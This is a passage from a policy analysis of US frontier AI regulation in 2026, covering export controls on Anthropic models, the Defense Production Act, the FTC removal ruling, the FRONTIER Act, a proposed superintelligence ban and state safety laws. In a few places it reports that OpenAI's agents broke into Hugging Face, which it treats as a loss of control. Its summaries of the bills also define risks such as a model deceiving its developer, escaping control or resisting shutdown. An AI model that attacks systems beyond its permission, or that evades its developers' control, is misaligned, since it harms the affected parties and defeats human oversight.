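These are strong objections, and the Supreme Court recently rejected a broad reading of an old statute in *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), when it held that an emergency-powers law did not let the president impose tariffs. But the Export Control Reform Act exempts most of Commerce's decisions from the ordinary rules for challenging an agency in court, so a challenger has to make a narrower argument, for example that the department had no power to act at all.

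Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, asked a court to cancel the letter, arguing that it exceeded the government's authority. On 30 June, 18 days after the controls began, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required", according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Courts usually dismiss a case once the government has withdrawn the order in dispute, so a judge may never decide whether the letter was lawful. Commerce could send a similar letter to Lab A at any time.

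Lab A could limit the damage from an export control by checking its customers' nationality in advance. An export control does not forbid a lab to train a model or sell it to Americans, so a lab that had already done these checks could, unlike Anthropic, keep serving its American customers. A model that is good at breaking into networks would then stay on sale in the United States.

### The Defense Production Act

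Under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, companies have to volunteer. Other parts of the Act let the president give them orders.

The president can require a company to accept a government contract and fill it before its other orders, if national defence needs it. He can also allocate materials, services and facilities. A priority order could require Lab A to provide computing power to the NSA before its other customers. Using such an order to keep Lab A's model off the market would be much harder, because the power exists to get things delivered. The allocation power is broader, and a bold president might use it to move computing power away from a dangerous training run. But presidents have rarely used it since the Cold War, and a court would probably want clearer authorization from Congress before accepting such a new use.

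During the February dispute, Hegseth threatened to use the Act to make Anthropic supply Claude on the Pentagon's terms. He also threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since one implied that Claude was essential to defence and the other that it was too dangerous to buy. Anthropic would have had good grounds to reject a priority order under the Act. Commerce's regulations let a company reject such an order if the buyer will not meet the company's regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something the company does not supply. Anthropic could have argued that its limits on surveillance and weapons were regular terms, and that it did not sell a version of Claude without them. Hegseth did not carry out his threat to use the Act, so no court has considered this argument.

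Section 705 of the Act may be more useful for safety. It lets the government demand information from companies, and a person who wilfully refuses can be fined up to $10,000 or imprisoned for up to a year. President Biden used it in October 2023 to require labs to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including the results of its safety tests. Commerce proposed a detailed reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finished it when Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025.

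A president could revive this idea and require Lab A to report its failed test. Lab A could object that Congress granted this power to study the country's industrial capacity, and that the power does not authorize permanent monitoring of one industry. Even if Lab A lost, it would only have to hand over information and could release the model the same day. Unlike section 708, the priority powers and section 705 lapse unless Congress renews them, so any new order would depend on a renewal being in force.

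### Who controls the agencies

The Commerce Department, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security have always answered to the president, who can dismiss their heads at will. The FTC used to be more independent. Congress allowed the president to remove its commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct, and in 1935 the Supreme Court upheld that protection in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*.

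Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic commissioner, without claiming any such reason, and she sued. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 for Trump in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to one president, so anyone who uses it must answer to him. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies, and the majority considered all three to be uses of executive power, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains.

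The president can now dismiss FTC commissioners for investigating a lab he likes or refusing to investigate one he dislikes. He may never need to, because commissioners who want to keep their jobs can guess what he wants and act on it.

The ruling also makes it harder to design a new regulator. People who worry about political interference often suggest an independent AI commission, but Congress probably can no longer protect the commissioners from dismissal if they write rules or bring cases. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court let the governors of the Federal Reserve keep their protection because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition", which a new commission would lack. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in dissent, asked why only the agency that handles monetary policy should be exempt from the rule.

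Congress still has other ways to restrain a president. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require a minimum number of commissioners to be present before an agency acts, or more than a simple majority vote. If the law also reserved some seats for the other party, commissioners from the president's party could not act alone against a lab. But such an agency would be slower in an emergency, and a president could stop it from acting by leaving seats empty.

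The Super Intelligence Force has no legal powers of its own. Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of it. Clayton is a former Wall Street lawyer who led the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term and has no background in technology, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). The other leaders are Ferguson of the FTC, Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon technology chief who had negotiated with Anthropic. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move*.

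The task force has to consult companies and the public and write a report on AI's risks and opportunities by 1 February 2027, 120 days after its announcement on 4 October. Under its charter, it is also supposed to examine existing laws and avoid overregulation, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. On 3 December it met the six companies that signed the White House Accord and set dates for carrying out the accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

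Clayton is unlikely to recommend a slowdown. He rejected a pause in a television interview on 30 September and argued that consumer-protection and product-liability laws can already deal with harm from AI. He compared AI to aviation, where the government promoted the industry and its safety at the same time. The comparison somewhat weakens his case for relying on existing laws, because Congress passed special laws for aviation, under which an airliner needs a federal certificate before it can carry passengers and the regulator can ground it.

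### Should the executive act alone?

Supporters of executive action can point to its speed. Commerce cut off two models on the day it wrote to Anthropic, whereas Congress gave the Pentagon a year and a half just to design a way to assess models. If a lab's model were helping criminals break into hospitals, few people would want to wait for a bill to pass. The executive branch also employs people who understand the threat. The NSA knows which weaknesses foreign governments exploit, and it can keep its test questions secret so that labs do not train their models to pass them. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes a government benchmark for measuring dangerous capabilities as the foundation any mandatory system would need.

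But a policy that one president can start quickly is also easy to stop. Biden's reporting requirement for labs lasted 15 months. The controls on Anthropic lasted 18 days, and its rivals learned little about what would trigger new ones. A lab deciding whether to spend a year on better safeguards needs to know what the rules will be when it finishes.

Critics also disagree about whether the June order is too weak or too strong. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* says the order shows little appetite for regulation. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the result an involuntary approval system in practice. The order's text supports CSIS's view, but OpenAI's experience later that month supports the foundation's. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. OpenAI's head,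 Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch. In early July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the go-ahead for a broad release.

No law required OpenAI to wait, but it had good reason to agree because the Commerce Department had switched off a rival's best models two weeks earlier. Informal pressure like this is also harder to challenge in court than an order, because a company that agrees to a request leaves little for a judge to overturn.

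This makes political favouritism the most serious objection. The Center for American Progress, which usually sides with Democrats, imagines an administration secretly giving the Republican Party early access to a new model before an election and refusing it to the Democrats. It also imagines a president holding back one company's model while approving a rival's in which his family has invested. It offers no evidence that either has happened, but the public would have no easy way to find out while the framework and the list of trusted partners stay secret. Conservatives and libertarians have reason to worry too. ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) supports the order's voluntary approach but warns that the review could favour established companies and give future administrations too much power over developers.

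The need to act quickly best justifies a short emergency order, but it does not justify keeping a model off the market indefinitely. The need to keep test questions secret does not justify keeping the rules secret too, because the government could publish the level of danger at which it will act, and its reasons for acting, without revealing how the NSA tests for that danger.

Some critics of the June letter want the government to have this power. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, with public disclosure, court review and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the decision. Anthropic complained that the standard used against Fable 5 would halt almost every new model if Commerce applied it to the whole industry. In the same statement, it said the government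 should be able to block unsafe releases under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

Trump could publish the August framework and promise written reasons for any future restriction without a new law, but he could also withdraw that promise at any time.

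## What Congress can do and why frontier AI bills have stalled

A statute would be harder to undo, because a president cannot repeal one. Congress can also require every frontier lab to follow a safety rule, including labs that sell nothing to the government and have signed no testing agreement, and set fines or prison terms for violations. A president cannot create such duties by order. Congress can also override state law. A president can tell the Justice Department to sue a state over its AI law, but the law stays in force unless a court finds that it conflicts with the Constitution or a valid federal law.

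Congress also controls funding, because the Constitution bars the Treasury from spending money that has not been appropriated by law. The draft AI bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June would have written CAISI into law and authorised $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. That is ten times CAISI's current budget. But an authorisation only sets a spending limit, so Congress would have had to provide the money in a separate bill.

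### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The most detailed plan for regulating the labs grew out of that draft. On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the House. It covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, the threshold Biden set for his reporting requirement in 2023, and it gives richer developers more duties.

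| Developer | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Additional duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large frontier | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Register; publish a safety plan and follow it; hire an outside auditor every year |
| Very large frontier | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire an independent verification organisation |

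A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the detailed rules. This official could raise the thresholds but not lower them, which could become a problem as training gets more efficient. For example, a lab that built a dangerous model with slightly fewer than 10^26 operations would have no obligations under the bill.

The bill is about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition does not cover job losses, and it applies only if the model does one of a few things, such as helping someone develop a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

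A large developer has to explain in its safety plan what level of ability it considers dangerous, how it tests for that level, and how it then decides whether to release the model or use it internally. Labs would still write these plans, but the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for them. A lab that broke its own plan would also break federal law and could owe up to $1 million a day.

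Developers would have to report a "critical safety incident" to the Under Secretary within 72 hours of having good reason to think one has happened. These incidents include loss of control of a model, theft of a model's weights, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The attack on Hugging Face would almost certainly have qualified as a loss of control.

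Suppose Lab A, whose model failed its hacking test, is a very large developer. It would not have to report the failure within 72 hours, because a failed test alone is not on the list. But it would have to follow its safety plan. If the plan requires such a model to stay in the lab until its safeguards improve, Lab A could not lawfully release it. If the plan is vaguer, Lab A could release the model as long as it published the test result at the same time, minus any details that would help an attacker.

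### Independent verification organisations

Lab A would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Under Secretary. The verifier would see the lab's unredacted records and report at least every six months on whether its safeguards are adequate. Under the bill, safeguards are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

This test is awkward for a safety inspector. A verifier who thought a model would speed up cancer research would have to tolerate more danger from it, and nobody can estimate the benefit or the danger with much confidence. A fixed limit on risk would be simpler, but it could keep a very useful model off the market because of a small danger. Drug regulators also weigh benefits against risks, but they have clinical trial results to help them.

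The verifier could recommend changes, and Lab A would have 14 days to describe what it was doing about them. The bill doesn't directly penalise a lab that rejects the advice, though the Under Secretary's rules might make some changes compulsory. If the verifier decided that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

Labs would choose their own verifiers, which gives them some reason to prefer a lenient one. To discourage this, the bill would revoke a verifier's licence if the models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had warned of the problem and the lab had ignored it. Labs may not object much to the verifiers because their power is modest, but giving private bodies any official role raises constitutional questions.

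### The emergency order

The Commerce Secretary's power to stop a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" would work in two stages:

1. **Provisional order.** The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and usually gives the lab a chance to fix the problem first. If there is no time for that, the order can take effect at once. It expires after 45 days at most.
2. **Final order.** The Secretary makes a written finding, after a hearing if the lab asks for one. The order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it by making a new finding on current facts.

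The penalty for breaking an order would be up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. Except for constitutional claims, no court could hear a challenge until the Secretary had issued a final order. Under this bill, the 18-day controls on Anthropic could have started and ended without a judge reviewing the evidence.

The procedure would still improve on the June letter. The Secretary would have to explain the danger and what would end the order, and send Congress a copy within three days. The public would see final orders, but not necessarily provisional ones.

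The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk loosely, as a "present or impending catastrophic risk". The risk has to exist now or soon, but the disaster could arguably be years away. The Secretary must apply the department's published test methods before making a finding, but only if it has published any, so a Secretary who wanted more discretion could choose not to publish them.

Anthropic argued in June that other public models could find the same flaws. That argument would also be weaker under the bill. The bill makes an exception for models that provide public information, but only if people can get that information from a source other than an AI model.

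Section 8 would be the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk, so Commerce could not use export controls for that purpose. Officials could still try to get around the limit by citing a different reason, such as espionage.

### Section 9(b) and Trahan's rewrite

In return for these duties, labs would get relief from some state laws. Section 9(b) would forbid states to impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers handle them, or incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the section's targets. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and enforce general laws. Their attorneys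 general could also sue labs for the federal penalties.

The word "new" in the clause leaves room to argue that existing state laws survive, which is not what the summary suggests. The clause also protects every AI developer, while the federal duties begin at 10^26 operations. A state therefore could not require a developer below that threshold to publish a plan for catastrophic risks, and no federal rule would either.

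The bill could also leave a period when large developers don't need to follow either a state safety plan or a federal one. Section 9 has no start date of its own, so it would apply as soon as the president signed the bill, but these developers would have at least a year to publish their first federal plan.

On 19 November, after the midterm elections, Trahan released an outline of a new version that changes 9(b) to floor preemption, meaning the federal law would displace only weaker state laws, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The 72-hour federal deadline for labs to report an incident would replace a state's 15-day deadline, for example, but not a 24-hour one. Courts would have to decide how to treat state laws that are stricter than the federal law in one respect and weaker in another.

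The rewrite would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when a lab uses AI to help build new models, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarise. That would address one of Amodei's two reasons for wanting to slow down. But Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. By 29 November she had not released the full text.

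Floor preemption removes much of what the technology industry wanted from the bill, because a lab would still have to check every state's law as well as the new federal one. But floor preemption also solves most of the problems with the original clause, because a state could keep its own rules wherever the federal law had none. I expect the labs to argue about this clause more than about audits. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said large developers and safety advocates both already support disclosure and outside auditing.

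### Approval before release

The FRONTIER Act lets a lab release a model unless the government finds a reason to stop it. In an essay in June, three months before he asked for an antitrust waiver, Amodei proposed a stricter system, like the one for aircraft, in which labs would have to submit new models for safety testing and the government could block a release.

The two approaches differ most when nobody is sure how dangerous a model is. Under the FRONTIER Act, Lab A could sell its model while the Commerce Secretary was still looking for evidence of an imminent risk. Under an aviation-style law, Lab A could not release the model until it passed its tests. The second approach is safer if the tests are good, but engineers know much more about how aircraft fail than anyone knows about how frontier models fail.

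David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised Trump on AI, objected to what he called a "DMV for AI". The DMV, or Department of Motor Vehicles, is the state office that issues driving licences, and it is notorious for its queues. Labs have reason to fear similar delays. If five labs each released six models a year, a regulator would have to review 30 models a year, and CAISI had completed only a little over 40 assessments by May. If a model waited three months for review, a rival could make it obsolete before its release.

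Regulators are slow partly because they lack staff and money, though, and Congress could set a deadline for each review. Labs also face delays even without a licensing law, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6. Most people who complain about the DMV would still want other drivers to be tested.

A more basic objection is that whoever controls approvals can abuse them. The FRONTIER Act makes the government justify each restriction, whereas an official with the power to approve models could delay a disfavoured lab by doing nothing. Congress could reduce this risk by treating a model as approved if the regulator missed its deadline, but an understaffed regulator would then let some dangerous models through.

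### The Sanders-Casar ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. According to Crowell & Moring, the bill would forbid the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public from it.

This would solve the problem that made Amodei ask for a waiver, because every American lab would have to stop at once, without any agreement among them. It also suits people who think nobody yet knows how to test a superintelligent system safely. If they are right, a verifier's report or a government certificate would offer little protection.

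What the ban would cover depends on how the bill defines superintelligence. Its criteria include the ability to speed up AI research, to get into secured systems without permission, and to keep running when a human tries to shut the system down. Current models already help with AI research, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The ban could therefore cover models people use today if meeting one criterion were enough, but if a system had to meet all of them, a lab might release a very dangerous system that met all but one.

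The pause would also have no fixed end. Congress can take years to create an agency, and opponents of AI would have a reason to delay its creation. Foreign labs could keep working in the meantime, and Liccardo says he hears this objection to AI safety rules in general. Supporters of a ban can reply that a race to build something uncontrollable is not worth winning, but how persuasive that is depends on how likely one thinks a loss of control is.

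### How the House divided the work

The way Congress handles bills stands in the way of a law more than voters do. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey in which 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, said the government has done too little to regulate AI.

The House sends each bill to the committees responsible for its subject. A committee can hold hearings, amend the bill in a session called a markup and send it to the full House. It can also ignore the bill, which is how most bills fail. The June draft was 269 pages long and covered subjects from school lessons to cybersecurity. As a single bill, it could have gone to as many as eight committees, and a dispute in one of them could have held up the rest of the bill.

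Obernolte and Trahan therefore split most of the draft into 11 bills. The House Science Committee approved the ones it received in July, but by 17 September none had reached the House floor. "It is a frustratingly slow process," Obernolte said that day, according to Saxena.

The FRONTIER Act, which contains the binding safety rules, went separately to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and suggested that the House could then recombine the pieces and vote on them in December, before the new Congress convenes. The House had not voted on the FRONTIER Act by early December.

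The draft had also divided people who want regulation. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) called it the best chance yet for significant federal action, but reported opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, opposed the draft's limits on state law. The leaders of a House commission on AI, including Ted Lieu, who sponsors the AI Kill Switch Act, said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Lieu had earlier led a House task force on AI with Obernolte.

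On 16 September Liccardo and 106 other House Democrats asked the Speaker, Mike Johnson, to cancel a recess and hold a vote on AI safeguards. They could not schedule the vote themselves because the majority party's leaders decide what reaches the floor. Democrats will gain that power in January.

### The Senate talks and the September objections

In the Senate, talks on a bipartisan safety bill had stalled by late September. The talks involved John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Cruz said he wanted to move forward, but "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill" (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). He and Klobuchar both said the committee would not act before the election. Cruz added that any markup would have to wait for the "lame duck",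 the weeks between an election and the start of the new Congress.

Senators who did not want to wait tried to pass bills by unanimous consent, which lets the Senate skip a committee vote and a long debate if no senator objects. This works mainly for uncontroversial bills.

John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried it on 16 September with his AI Emergency Button Act, which would require developers of advanced AI to build in a kill switch. The companies, not the government, would decide when to use it. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study the dangers, but Kennedy refused because he thought another study would add delay.

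On 29 September, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act in the same way. Warner's office said Cruz objected (Belmore 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). That morning, Semafor had published Cruz's complaint about the slow talks.

One senator's objection can stop even a very popular bill. The House voted 417 to 3 for a bill meant to stop data centres from raising other people's electricity costs. The next day, Democrat Martin Heinrich blocked it in the Senate because he considered it too weak. He then asked for unanimous consent for his own version, which a Republican blocked, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans*.

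A bill can still pass after an objection, but its supporters must use the ordinary procedure, which takes floor time and usually 60 votes. The majority leader has little reason to give floor time to a bill that senators haven't agreed on.

### The votes Democrats will lack in January

Democrats will control the committees and the floor schedule in both houses from 3 January, so they will be able to hold the hearings and votes that they could not get this autumn. They will still need Republicans for most of what follows. These figures assume that every member votes and every Democrat supports the bill:

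| Step | Votes needed | Democratic votes | Republican votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 260 | 0 |
| Pass the Senate by unanimous consent | No objections | 56 | None of the 44 Republicans may object |
| End a Senate filibuster | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Pass the Senate after debate ends | 51 | 56 | 0 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260 | 30, or 28 if Democrats win both Louisiana runoffs |
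| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

The assumption that all Democrats will agree is optimistic. Trahan and Lieu, both Democrats, disagreed about the June draft, and the party includes supporters of both the FRONTIER Act and the Sanders-Casar ban, so it will not easily settle on one bill. But some Republicans, like Kennedy, also want safety rules, so winning the support of four Republican senators seems possible.

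Democrats could avoid the filibuster by using budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass certain tax and spending bills by a simple majority. A reconciliation bill might fund a testing body, but Senate rules exclude provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental, which would probably rule out a duty to publish a safety plan. Trump could also veto a reconciliation bill.

The veto is therefore the larger obstacle. Trump's position on federal safety rules is not entirely clear, but his administration has opposed a similar state bill. In February the White House told a Utah legislator that it was "categorically opposed" to his AI bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill, which also used the 10^26 threshold and would have required safety plans and incident reports, died in the state Senate.

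That letter is weak evidence of how Trump would treat a federal bill, because his administration wants one national standard and objects to states writing their own. The original FRONTIER Act would give him part of that standard in exchange for duties he might otherwise reject. Trahan's rewrite would leave stricter state laws in force, so he would have less reason to sign it.

The calendar makes a deal this winter harder. A president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a bill. If Congress has adjourned for good by then, he can block the bill by not signing it. This is called a pocket veto, and Congress cannot override it. Trump could block a bill that reached him after 22 December this way, even if both houses had passed it by huge majorities.

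## State laws and the dispute over federal preemption

If Congress passes nothing this winter, state laws will be the only binding safety laws written for frontier labs. California's law has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's law and the first parts of Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. Since 2025, the Trump administration and its allies in Congress have been trying to stop states from regulating AI.

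### What lets a state regulate a lab

A state can pass almost any law to protect its residents unless something forbids it, whereas Congress has only the powers that the Constitution gives it. A state's laws can also apply to a lab whose offices are elsewhere. New York's law, for example, covers any frontier model that a developer builds, offers or runs even partly in the state. States can also use older laws. On 14 October, eight states sued OpenAI under their general laws against unfair and deceptive practices, as Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC*.

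The Constitution does set limits. One is federal preemption, though state frontier laws have no federal safety statute to conflict with yet.

States also may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden trade between states too heavily. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the pork eaten there came from other states. That ruling helps California defend its AI law, which treats labs alike wherever they are based.

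The First Amendment, which restricts a state's power to make companies speak, is a less predictable limit. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle hate speech and disinformation. A lab could argue that a requirement to publish its views on catastrophic risk is similar. California would reply that the lab only has to describe safety checks on its own product.

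### Three laws from one template

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). He had vetoed its stricter predecessor, SB 1047, in 2024.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act that December only after legislators agreed to change it. She complained that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The amendments she signed in March 2026 brought it close to California's law. Illinois followed on 6 July with SB 315.

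The table compares GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Large developer | Over $500 million in revenue the previous year | Same | Same |
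| Safety framework (large developers) | Publish one and follow it | Same | Same, from 2028 |
| Report with each new model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration (large developers) | None | Every two years; labs share the costs | Every year; labs share the costs |
| Outside auditor (large developers) | Not required | Not required | Every year, from 2028 |
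| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which can also write rules | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General; the new office for registration | Attorney General; the agency for registration |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with later dates for the framework and audit |

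None of these laws lets an official block a model for being dangerous. If Lab A's model failed its hacking test, the lab could publish a summary of the result and release the model the same day, unless its own framework forbade the release.

The laws also define serious incidents narrowly. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. California's law was in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The attack doesn't appear to have hurt anyone, so OpenAI would probably have had to report it only if the agents had deceived the company to get around its controls, in a way that materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. The FRONTIER Act would count a loss of control even if nobody was hurt.

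### How a lab's own framework binds it

SB 53 requires a large developer to write down how it will assess and reduce catastrophic risks and then to follow that plan, but it doesn't set a level of safety that models must reach. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, as published by Public.Law, lets the Attorney General sue a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework".

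Suppose Lab A promises in its framework not to release a model that writes working attack code until outside testers have confirmed its safeguards. A rival then launches a similar model, and Lab A releases its own without waiting for the testers. California could seek a penalty of up to $1 million for the violation. The state would have to prove only that Lab A had broken its own rule, not that the model was dangerous or had harmed anyone.

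This approach uses the labs' expertise and spares legislators from writing technical tests that might soon be out of date. But it also gives labs a reason to promise less. A promise to use "appropriate safeguards" is much harder to enforce than a promise to pass a particular test. The framework must cover ten topics, including security and the use of outside evaluators, but California only requires a lab to describe how it "approaches" them. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the two states' framework requirements identical. New York, however, requires a description "in detail", and its new office could demand more through rule-making.

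A lab can also change its framework, but it must publish and justify any material change within 30 days. A lab could try to weaken a rule, release a model under the weaker version and publish the change a few weeks later. California could object that the previously published version still applied at release, but the statute doesn't clearly settle this.

Officials would also need to find out that a lab had broken its promise. SB 53 forbids large developers from making misleading statements about their compliance and protects employees who work on safety risks if they report violations. An earlier draft would have required yearly outside audits from 2030 (CalMatters, *SB 53*, 2025), but legislators removed that requirement.

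### Auditors in Illinois and California

Illinois became the first state to require audits. The lab chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see the unredacted documents. The lab must publish the report within 30 days of receiving it, with redactions for matters such as trade secrets and security.

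The auditor checks whether the lab has followed its framework and met the law's disclosure rules, so a lab that followed a weak framework could get a good report. Still, an outside audit gives the Attorney General evidence that would otherwise depend on an employee coming forward.

California added two laws on auditing on 9 September 2026. SB 813 sets up a system for independent verification organisations, which the FRONTIER Act would also use. The state's Government Operations Agency will set requirements for their expertise, methods and independence, and bring together experts and others to help identify safety standards. The system is voluntary and starts on 1 January, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney.

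The second law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity, as CIO Dive reported. An earlier version applied its minimum standards to audits required by any state statute, according to the California Senate Committee on Governmental Organization's *AB 1405* (2025). SB 53 doesn't require an audit, so the registry may matter little to frontier labs unless California adds an audit requirement. The two laws would make adding one easier, because the state would already have a list of auditors and some experience judging them.

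### The federal campaign against state laws

The first federal attempt to block state AI laws was a ten-year moratorium in Trump's 2025 tax and spending bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July 2025. Opposition was weaker than the margin suggests, because Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed.

In November 2025, Trump asked Congress to put a ban on state AI regulation in the annual defence bill. Jack Reed, the top Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called it a giveaway to Big Tech, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI regulation ban eludes White House despite defense bill push*. Mike Rogers, the Republican who chairs the House committee, objected on procedural grounds. He said that, by custom, an unrelated measure goes into the defence bill only if both parties' leaders on the committees responsible for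 that measure agree, and they did not. The final text, released in December, omitted the ban. The same custom could hinder the antitrust exemption this year.

Trump then acted alone. The White House's *Executive Order 14365* (2025), signed on 11 December, gave federal agencies several ways to put pressure on states:

- The Justice Department would create a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court.
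- The Commerce Department would publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days.
- States on that list would lose access to some federal broadband money, namely funds for purposes other than building networks. Other agencies would consider similar conditions on their grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) would consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.
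- The FTC would explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws that make models change truthful answers.

Pam Bondi, then the Attorney General, set up the AI Litigation Task Force on 9 January 2026, according to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*. The Justice Department created a separate task force for AI misuse in November, according to Dille (2026), *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*.

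On 20 March, the White House published a legislative framework that asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The December order had told the officials drafting a proposal to exempt some state laws from preemption, including those on child safety and on how states buy and use AI. In June, a draft bill by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan proposed a three-year ban on state laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Their later FRONTIER Act narrowed the ban, and Trahan's rewrite would keep stricter state laws.

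Some of the campaign had little to do with frontier safety. A federal proposal in July cited Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, as Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. Colorado had already repealed that law.

The pressure has had mixed results. Illinois passed its law after Trump's order, and Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law despite industry's request for a veto. In Utah, the White House opposed a safety bill by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, who plans to reintroduce it next session.

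### Why an executive order cannot override a state law

The Constitution makes itself, federal statutes and treaties supreme over state law. Agency rules can also override state law if Congress has given the agency that power. An order from the president to his officials is none of these, so it does not override state law by itself.

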